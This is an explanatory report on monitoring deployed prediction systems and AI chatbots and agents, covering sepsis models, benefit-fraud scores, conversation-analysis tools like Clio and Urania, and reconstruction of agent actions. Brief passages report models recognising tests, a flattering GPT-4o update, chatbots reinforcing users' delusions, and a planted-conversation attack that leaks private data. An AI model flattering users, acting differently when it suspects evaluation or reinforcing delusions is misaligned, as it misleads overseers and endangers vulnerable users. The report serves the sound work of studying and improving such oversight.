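Suppose the office checks 50 sampled applications a month. If it finds no errors in the first month, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 6 per cent. The score could still be missing more than 100 errors a month, which is more than it finds. If a year of checks finds errors in 24 of 600 applications, the estimated rate is 4 per cent, with a range of about 2.7 to 5.9 per cent. The score then misses between 49 and 106 errors a month and finds 80, so it catches between 43 and 62 per cent of all errors. If the rate of missed errors doubled from 4 to 8 per cent, the office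 would need about 190 checks to detect the change, which would take just under four months.

These checks burden applicants who have done nothing wrong. At a 4 per cent error rate, they make up 48 of the 50 people checked each month, on top of the 120 whom the office already investigates needlessly. The office can reduce the burden by having someone review the file without contacting the applicant unless a discrepancy appears. But a lighter review may miss errors that a full investigation would find, so the office should run both on a few files to measure how much the lighter one misses.

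### When acting on a prediction hides its errors

In medicine, a prediction often changes the outcome, whereas flagging a benefit application does not change whether the form contains an error. Suppose a hospital's model gives an alert for 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. If staff treat them and prevent 12 of those cases, the records show only 18 patients deteriorating. The model's precision then appears to be 18 per cent, when it is really 30 per cent. The more cases staff prevent, the lower the precision appears. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, precision appeared to be about 65 per cent below its true value. A hospital that relied on such figures might retrain or abandon a model that was helping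 patients.

Looking only at patients who received ordinary care avoids the problem of altered outcomes, but overall error rates for this group are misleading because most of these patients have low scores and the mix changes as staff come to trust the model more. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, instead check the model's calibration at each level of risk. Among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent, for example, they check whether the share who fall ill has moved away from its earlier level. This method does not require anyone to estimate how likely staff were to treat each patient.

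The method works if either of two assumptions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would fare without treatment. The comparison can also take account of recorded facts that influence doctors, but the assumption fails if doctors act on something unrecorded, such as a patient looking grey. The second assumption is that any bias from such unrecorded reasons stays constant over time. For example, if untreated patients at a given risk level always do 3 points better than all patients at that level would without treatment, this difference cancels out when the hospital compares this year with last year.

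Feng and colleagues built a CUSUM chart on this comparison. It estimates normal performance from past patients only, simulates many sequences of outcomes in which nothing has changed, and uses them to set an alarm limit that moves as new patients arrive. In simulations, the false alarm rate exceeded the intended 10 per cent when the chart started with few patients, and approached it as the starting sample grew. Clinicians' heavy reliance on the model barely delayed the alarm when risks changed about equally at both ends of the scale. It caused a long delay when the change was concentrated among high-risk patients, where a hospital may most need the alarm, because staff treated nearly all of these patients and few remained in the data. In another simulation, doctors began to rely more on a hidden risk factor just as the model deteriorated, and the chance of detecting the fall in performance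 dropped by 30 per cent.

The researchers also ran the chart on records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, with a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. They trained the model on patients from before June 2019 and started monitoring that December. The sum began to rise in May 2020, but the alarm came only late that year. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, so the researchers could not identify the cause from the alarm alone.

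Ansari and colleagues object that a chart of this kind shows that performance has changed but not by how much. Their alternative estimates the effect of the treatment and adds the prevented cases back in:

true precision = observed precision − (effect of the model on the outcome rate ÷ share of patients with an alert)

In the hospital example, the alerts prevented 12 cases among 1,000 patients, an effect of −0.012, and 10 per cent of patients had an alert. True precision is 0.18 + 0.012 ÷ 0.10, or 30 per cent. The number of prevented cases is hard to know because the hospital needs a sound estimate of how well the treatment works. That estimate assumes no important hidden differences between treated and untreated patients, which the hospital can't test from its records. The correction also applies only where the model makes one prediction per patient and influences staff through alerts alone.

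Withholding the alert from a few randomly chosen patients would avoid most of these assumptions, but it could put those patients at risk once staff depend on the alerts. Withholding alerts is easier to justify for a new model whose benefit is still uncertain.

The benefits office could create the same problem. If it starts telephoning flagged applicants before the investigation, some may correct their forms. Investigators would then close those files as "no error", and measured precision would fall even though the flags were correct. The office can prevent this by recording each correction as an error found.

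### Watching many measures at once

A real plan has more than one indicator, and each adds false alarms. If the office applies the two-standard-error rule to 20 independent measures, each has a 2.5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given month. The chance of at least one false alarm that month is about 40 per cent, and the office should expect six over a year. After a few of these, staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

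The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk among the measures. If the monthly chance of any false alarm is to stay at 5 per cent, each of the 20 measures can have a 0.25 per cent chance of raising one. For the precision measure, this sets the trigger at 60 errors, the figure already in the plan, but it lowers the chance of noticing a fall to 30 per cent in its first full month from 84 per cent to 53 per cent. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* points to newer procedures that limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Some of these remain valid however often the overseer looks at the results. The newer procedures suit a hospital with hundreds of measures. The benefits office can probably manage by letting only four or five measures trigger an action and using the others to find the cause after an alarm.

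### The Epic sepsis model

A performance figure depends heavily on what people count, as the history of one hospital model shows. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of patient record software, released a model that uses each patient's record to estimate their risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

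Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital from 2018 and 2019, and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model gave an alert in 18 per cent of stays and still missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases. Only about 12 per cent of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

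The sepsis model's labels, rather than drift, probably explain why it was less accurate than claimed. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. A model trained on such labels can score well by recognising what staff have already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and left out scores from after treatment had begun. A hospital that compared each month's results with its first month might never have found the problem, because the model could have been equally poor from the start.

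Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and hospitals can train it on their own patients.

Large independent evaluations took several more years. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, which ran in the background on the same patients. With cut-offs set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old one. The cut-off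 needed to catch that share of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases than it expected.

The comparison may somewhat overstate the new version's performance, because staff saw its alerts, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis. The alert would then help produce the diagnosis it predicted, which is the opposite of the bias in the previous example. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff, and their AUC of 0.89 is within the same range.

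Dutta and colleagues also applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits and scores. The AUC was 0.89 with Sepsis-3, 0.94 with the definition used for American hospital quality reports, and 0.85 with the one used for public health surveillance. A hospital that switched definitions mid-year could therefore record a clear rise or fall in AUC even if the model had not changed. Weekly checks found no drift, although the study lasted less than six months.

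The unit of counting made an even bigger difference in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated a model that calculates a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers counted each hospital stay once, using its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every correct one. When they evaluated predictions hour by hour throughout the stay, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. The first method leaves out false alerts that a sepsis patient triggered long before falling ill, though a nurse still has to deal with them. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to reduce the burden, lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. The three hospitals used the general version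 of the model without local training, so a locally trained version may perform better.

According to Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organisations were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 were still using the old one.

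## Monitoring chatbots and agents

The benefits office can count the score's mistakes because an investigation eventually shows whether a flag was right. If the office also puts a chatbot on its website, an applicant might ask it whether she must declare a lodger who pays in groceries. That question has several good answers and many bad ones. If the chatbot answers wrongly, she may find out only when her payment stops months later, or never. The office does not automatically learn whether the answer was good, so someone has to read the conversation and judge it against a written standard.

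People can read a few hundred chats a week. But more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so a provider of that size needs a model to do most of the reading. Users' ratings are a poor substitute because people may like answers that flatter them. This weakness contributed to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Tests before launch also become less informative when models identify a conversation as a likely test, which Rao and colleagues note has happened.

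### From conversations to an estimate

The provider starts with a random sample of conversations or, for an agent, action logs, because complaints would mostly show problems that users notice. A random sample represents only the products it comes from. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), for example, covers consumer plans and leaves out the coding agent Codex and the enterprise and education products. An office that bought a business version can learn little about its own chats from consumer figures.

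Next, software strips out names, addresses and other personal data. Deleting names is not enough, because a baker with a rare illness in a village of 100 people is still easy to identify. Stripping too much also causes problems. If the software removes a user's age, nobody can tell later whether the chatbot was talking to a child.

A model then classifies each conversation by answering fixed questions about it. The benefits office might ask whether the chatbot discussed eligibility and, if so, whether its answer contradicted the rules. Asking these separately lets the office see whether bad answers have increased because the chatbot answers eligibility questions less accurately or because more people are asking them. The questions also need a "nothing wrong" option. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the company's model Claude,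 if asked to criticise every conversation, will find a fault in each, however small. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that AI judges reviewing millions of conversations have also found faults that users apparently did not notice.

People then read a sample to check the classifier, which intrudes on users' privacy and strains the readers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models and that the chats can contain sensitive personal information. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team reviewing disturbing ChatGPT messages could not keep up with them.

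Human reviewers also disagree with one another. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians reached the same verdict on a response in 71 to 77 per cent of cases. A classifier that matches one clinician's verdict three-quarters of the time does about as well as a second clinician. Requiring 95 per cent agreement would make little sense until the clinicians had resolved more of their disagreements. Two people should read each checked conversation, and the provider should add their decisions on disputed cases to the written standard.

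### Rare harms and false alarms

The share of conversations that the classifier flags is usually a bad estimate of how common a harm is. Suppose a provider classifies a million conversations, of which 0.1 per cent, or 1,000, are harmful. The classifier catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

Correct alarms: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

False alarms: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

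Share of alarms that are correct: 900 ÷ 10,890 ≈ 8 per cent

The classifier flags 1.089 per cent of all conversations, almost eleven times the true rate. If the provider knows both error rates, it can correct for them with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.001, which is the correct 0.1 per cent. But the result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the provider believes that rate is 0.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the estimate more than doubles, to 0.21 per cent. If it believes the rate is 1.1 per cent, the estimate falls below zero. People would have to read about 10,000 harmless conversations to measure the false alarm rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, which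 is still as large as the rate the provider wants to estimate.

Reading a sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. If people read 1,000 of the 10,890 and find 83 harmful ones, the provider can estimate that about 900 of the flagged conversations are harmful, with a range of roughly 700 to 1,100. Dividing 900 by the catch rate of 0.9 gives an estimate of 1,000 harmful conversations in total.

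The catch rate is harder to measure, because the 100 missed conversations are scattered among 989,110 unflagged ones. Someone who read 1,000 of these at random would find no harmful ones about nine times out of ten, but there could still be nearly 3,000 misses. Providers can instead test the classifier on known harmful conversations, but somebody has often already noticed these, so the measured catch rate is probably too high. If the real rate is 60 per cent, there are 1,500 harmful conversations in total instead of 1,000. Reading conversations that scored just below the cut-off helps find some of the misses.

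Running a second classifier on the flagged conversations raises the share of alarms that are correct. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps 810 of the correct alarms and about 100 of the false ones, so 89 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct, but it misses another 90 harmful conversations. Two models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes, however, so the gain will be smaller in practice.

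The rate is also hard to follow over time, because a new version of the chatbot can change the classifier's errors. Suppose the new version mentions crisis hotlines more often, and the classifier now wrongly flags 1.2 per cent of harmless conversations instead of 1 per cent. If the provider keeps the old error rates in the formula, the estimated rate of harm rises from 0.10 to 0.32 per cent, even though the true rate has not changed. People therefore need to check a fresh sample of flagged conversations after each new version. When the classifier itself changes, the provider should run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations for a few weeks, to tell a change in the measurement from a change in the chatbot.

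### Clio and its successors

Classifiers detect only harms that someone has already defined. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for. In the process that *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes, a model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and uses them to group similar summaries. A model then gives each group a title and a short description, and analysts browse the groups on a map or as a hierarchy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

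Clio protects privacy in four steps. The model leaves private details out of the summaries, and the system drops groups with too few conversations or accounts. The model then leaves private details out of the group descriptions, and another model deletes any group whose description still contains them. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final groups. In a separate accuracy test, Clio sorted 94 per cent of 19,476 synthetic conversations into the right categories, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

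Anthropic drops some of this protection when it uses Clio for safety work. It switches off the minimum group size and the final deletion step, and lets a few authorised staff link the results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio revealed a large group of conversations in which users of many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them.

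Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. For each group of conversations, they compared a "concern score" from another model with the share of conversations that the classifiers flagged. The two measures broadly matched, with a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers often wrongly flagged people asking for help with CVs or discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They flagged only 31 per cent of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. The researchers treated the concern score as correct, but it could also be wrong, so a gap between the two measures is best treated as a reason for a person to investigate.

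Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can easily miss a single case of extreme misuse. It can't establish what a user intended or what happened after the chat ended, and finding no suspicious group doesn't prove there is no problem. Its privacy protection depends on models following instructions and has no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that planted conversations can make such a system leak private details. The test used a local copy with synthetic medical chats, and Anthropic considers the attack impractical on its live service.

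Google researchers have built an alternative that does come with a guarantee. The system that Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, propose satisfies differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect what the system publishes. For two sets of conversations x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any possible result E of the method M:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

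The smaller ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) are, the less an observer can learn about whether a particular conversation was in the data. Urania adds random noise when it forms groups and counts their members. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts too. The model that writes the published summary receives only the most frequent keywords, not the conversations. The summary loses detail as a result, and it could omit a new kind of harm if no keyword on the list fits. The guarantee also applies to single conversations, so a person with 50 of them in the data gets weaker protection.

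Anthropic still uses Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each design a study of about 250,000 conversations. The teams received only descriptions of groups of conversations, with counts. Anthropic reviewed these first and edited or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups in each study, for example where a description revealed how users had got around its safeguards. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed.

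Privacy protections in the pilot also made badly worded questions hard to catch, because nobody could read the underlying conversations. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but those chats are more casual than typical Claude use, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it suspected faulty wording.

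Anthropic also warns that Claude tends to exaggerate when it describes groups. For example, a correct answer given without hedging may end up in a group labelled "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. The 2024 accuracy tests covered conversation topics, so they are no evidence that Claude can judge a chatbot's behaviour or a user's feelings. Anthropic therefore recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended groups to understand what each category contains.

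### OpenAI's measurements of sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI published results from measuring a problem, changing the system and measuring again. The work covered conversations showing signs of psychosis or mania, conversations about suicide or self-harm, and conversations suggesting that a user had become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. With help from more than 170 clinicians, OpenAI wrote guides describing good and bad responses in each area, and used them both to train the model and to measure its behaviour.

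On 3 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks in long sessions. It compared the updated model with the 15 August version, except in the clinicians' ratings, where it used the older GPT-4o for comparison.

| Area | Weekly users affected | Messages affected | Fall in poor responses in live use | Fall in poor responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Good responses in automated tests, August and October |
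|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

These small percentages represent many people. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Based on that figure, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

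The automated tests probably make the improvement look larger than it was. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models were handling badly. The August version was therefore almost bound to score poorly, and an equally good model that failed on different cases would have scored better. Models also graded the answers. The results from live use don't depend on hand-picked cases, but they can't show how much of the fall came from the new model and how much from the other safeguards. The addendum also reports that the rate of invented answers on a factual quiz rose slightly, from 49 to 52 per cent.

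Outsiders could not verify the most important figures. OpenAI reported a 65 per cent fall in poor responses in live use but not the rates themselves, so the drop could have been from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent. It acknowledged that it has to tolerate false alarms from its classifiers to catch enough real cases, but neither document gives the classifiers' error rates. If 0.01 per cent of messages are real cases, wrongly flagging one in every 10,000 harmless messages would produce about as many false alarms as there are real cases. The documents also contain no information about what happened to the users. OpenAI cautioned that later measurements may not be directly comparable with these, because its tools change.

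Platformer, a technology newsletter, hoped that OpenAI would publish updated figures within six months or a year, to show whether the harms had become rarer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, gives results from internal tests but no new prevalence figures. Judging conversations one at a time can mislead, because a request that looks harmless may mean something else given what the user wrote last week. To address this, OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in rare, high-risk cases. In tests spanning several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes about the user.

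Some independent evidence now indicates that chatbots respond better to users in crisis than they used to. In August 2026 Transluce, an organisation that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The companies had withdrawn the older models from their consumer apps, so Transluce could test them only through the interface for developers, and they may have behaved differently in the apps. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real use to help Transluce make the simulations more realistic. But many of the invented users were deliberately difficult cases, so the percentages measure how a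 model responds in such situations, and only the companies can count how often the situations arise.

### Reconstructing what an agent did

An agent can do harm through its actions even if every message it writes reads well, so overseers need a record of what it did. But checking each action separately makes false alarms more frequent. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions and its errors are independent, about 39 per cent of harmless 50-action tasks will contain at least one false alarm. It is usually better to judge the whole task first, and then look at individual actions when something seems wrong.

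The record of an agent's actions is often split among several organizations, and each part can look normal on its own. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the main difficulties of monitoring. Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to arrange interviews, and an applicant receives a letter closing her claim. The model's provider has the text that the model received and produced, and the agent software's supplier has the sequence of actions. The city registry has a record of a query, the calendar company has a record of a deleted appointment, and the mail service has the letter.

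To find the cause, the office has to put the records in order, but the companies may use different case numbers and their clocks may not match. If the agent works through a caseworker's login, the mail service will log the caseworker as the sender of the letter. The applicant complained after six weeks, but the provider may have deleted its record after 30 days. Other companies may refuse to share theirs because they contain trade secrets or other people's data. If each of the five companies has a usable record nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the office can reconstruct the full sequence only 59 per cent of the time. Running the task again is a poor substitute, because the agent may act differently and the registry entry may have changed.

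An agent's provider can't track all of the agent's effects alone. Soon after launching Claude's ability to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations in which Claude did so. But Clio analyses only conversations and can't follow their effects in other companies' systems. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't ensure a record of those effects either, because it binds a deployer only for logs under its own control.

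The office should therefore keep its own record of every request the agent sends to another system and every reply it gets, with one identifier for the whole task. The agent needs its own login, so that nobody mistakes its actions for a caseworker's. Contracts should require the other companies to preserve their logs once the office reports a problem. Before launch, someone should pick a few finished test tasks and try to explain each action from the records alone. If nobody can explain why the agent sent a letter in a test, they probably won't be able to explain one sent to a real applicant two months later.

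## Measuring effects that take months or years

A system can meet its targets every month and still do harm over several years. The precision of the benefits office's score could stay near 40 per cent while the score gradually concentrated investigations in one part of the city, needless investigations pushed families into debt, or investigators lost the ability to find errors without a flag. To detect such effects, the office has to compare what happened over a long period with what would have happened without the score.

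### Finding errors only where the office looks

Suppose half of the applicants live in the east of the city and half in the west, and the office starts by investigating 100 people in each. It finds errors in 38 of the eastern files and 42 of the western ones. From then on, it divides its 200 monthly investigations in proportion to the errors it found the month before. If w is the west's share of investigations this month, its share next month is

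w′ = 0.42w ÷ [0.42w + 0.38(1 − w)]

In the second month the west's share rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent, which matches its share of the errors. But the office now finds more errors in the west partly because it looks there more often, so the share keeps rising.

| | Investigations, west and east | Errors found | People investigated needlessly, west and east | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 100 and 100 | 80 | 58 and 62 | 40% |
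| After one year | 154 and 46 | 82 | 89 and 29 | 41% |
| After three years | 195 and 5 | 84 | 113 and 3 | 42% |

Precision improves slightly, so the monthly report shows only improvement. Yet after three years, an honest applicant in the west is more than thirty times as likely to face a needless investigation as one in the east, and nearly all eastern errors go unnoticed. The example assumes that extra investigations in the west remain as productive as the first ones. In practice, the office would probably run out of suspicious files there, which would slow the shift.

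The arithmetic is based on *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), which models software that tells police where to patrol. The model represents the police records as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each district. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour. If she finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent to the other, she eventually goes only to the second. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance and on the number of balls at the start, so no one can tell from the records that the rates are equal. The urn keeps every past incident, so it changes more slowly than the office's month-by-month rule.

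The researchers also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, starting from 609 and 379 recorded incidents. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7 per cent of patrols to the busier district, but in the simulation its share rose to 100 per cent. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

Their remedy is to give a discovered crime less weight the more often police visit the district. The office can do something similar by dividing the errors it finds in each district by the number of investigations there. After one year, this gives 65 ÷ 154 for the west and 17 ÷ 46 for the east, or 42 and 37 per cent, which is close to the true rates. After three years, the office has only five eastern files a month to calculate with, so it has to start correcting early and keep up its random checks of unflagged applications in both districts. The correction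 also won't help if investigators apply different standards in the two districts, for example by recording trivial mistakes as errors only in the west.

### Delayed effects on the people scored

A rule that treats two groups equally at the moment of decision can leave one of them worse off later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, demonstrate this with a model of a bank that lends according to credit scores. The average score of a group changes by

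Δμ = Σ π(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the probability that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the average change in the borrower's score after a loan. In the simulations, repaying a loan raises the score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A borrower's score therefore rises on average only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds.

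Suppose a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan. The bank then profits only from lending to people with more than an 80 per cent chance of repaying, and these people's credit scores also rise on average. Suppose a regulator then requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. If one group has lower scores, the bank complies partly by lending to riskier people in that group. Among 100 new borrowers with a 60 per cent chance of repaying, 60 repay and gain 75 points each, while 40 default and lose 150 each, an average loss of 15 points per borrower.

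Liu and colleagues ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With these costs, requiring equal lending rates across groups lowered the average score of black borrowers. Requiring equal rates only among people who would repay had about the same effect on that average as lending purely for profit. When a default cost the bank ten times its profit on a good loan, the bank lent so cautiously that neither rule lowered the average.

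The results come from a simulation of a single round of lending with assumed gains and losses, not from following real borrowers. The model assumes that refused applicants lose nothing. It measures a loan's effect on a borrower only by the change in their credit score, so the benefit of buying a car to get to work counts only if it changes that score. The researchers also found that equal lending rates do harm in fewer situations if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays. The study therefore supports following borrowers over time more strongly than it supports abandoning equal lending rates.

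Later methods try to account for delayed effects within the system itself. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) requires a trained model to keep later harm within a limit. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes algorithms that estimate delayed effects from later data and use the estimates to adjust decisions. These methods work only if someone has recorded what happened to people after the decisions.

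The benefits office could easily miss a delayed effect of this kind. Its plan checks that lone parents and other applicants are wrongly flagged at the same rate, 6 per cent. But if an investigation delays payment by six weeks, a couple with savings may cope while a lone parent misses the rent and borrows at high interest. When she applies again the next year, her file is more complicated and the score is more likely to flag it.

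### Changes in how staff work

Staff can also change in ways that the system's own figures do not show. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a larger trial, they used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether doctors who had become used to the software did worse on the days without it.

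The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, carried out both sets without the software's help. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

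Other changes at the clinics could also explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests that this workload may have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may instead have changed their habits. The drop was largest at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, a pattern that chance alone tends to produce.

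On days when the software was running, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which is also less than the 28.4 per cent they found before it was introduced. Perhaps they relied on the software so heavily that they did worse with it than they had without it. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered the detection rates both with and without the software, and the drop from 28.4 to 25.3 per cent was not statistically significant.

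The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the period and 27.2 per cent after it. The margin of error allows a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but their detection rate afterwards was not significantly different from their rate before.

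Both results may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software when the researchers tested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A temporary lapse in attention would therefore appear only in the Polish figures. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites as reassuring a three-year study in which unaided detection did not decline. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve with practice over such a long period, which could hide a loss caused by the software.

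Staff can also return to old habits. In 2011, Kentucky made judges consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Megan Stevenson, a law professor at George Mason University, found that the share released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. According to The Intercept (2020), more than half of this gain had disappeared by the start of 2016, and Stevenson explained that judges "were going back to their prior ways". An evaluation after six months would have overestimated the reform's lasting effect by a factor of more than two. A monthly check of the score's accuracy would have missed the reversal, because judges had changed how they used the score. In a report on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) conclude that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

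### Comparison groups and staggered introduction

The most direct way to find out what would have happened without a system is to leave a randomly chosen group outside it. This works if the two groups differ only in whether the system is used, and if its use in one group does not affect the other. The Polish clinics may have failed the second condition, because the same doctors worked on days with the software and days without it. If the software changed their habits, it also affected the patients they examined without it. Comparing only those days would have suggested that the software raised detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, even though both figures were below the rate before it was introduced. The benefits office should therefore have different investigators handle the two groups.

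Measuring slow effects can require very large groups. Suppose that 10 per cent of eligible applicants normally give up their claim within a year, and that the score raises this to 15 per cent among the tenth of applicants it flags. Across all applicants, the share rises only from 10 to 10.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this rise, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the office needs about 45,500 people in each group, or almost four years of applications. If it also runs the score silently on the comparison group, it can compare only the people flagged in each group. It then needs about 540 flagged people in each group, or five and a half months of applications, plus a year to see who gives up.

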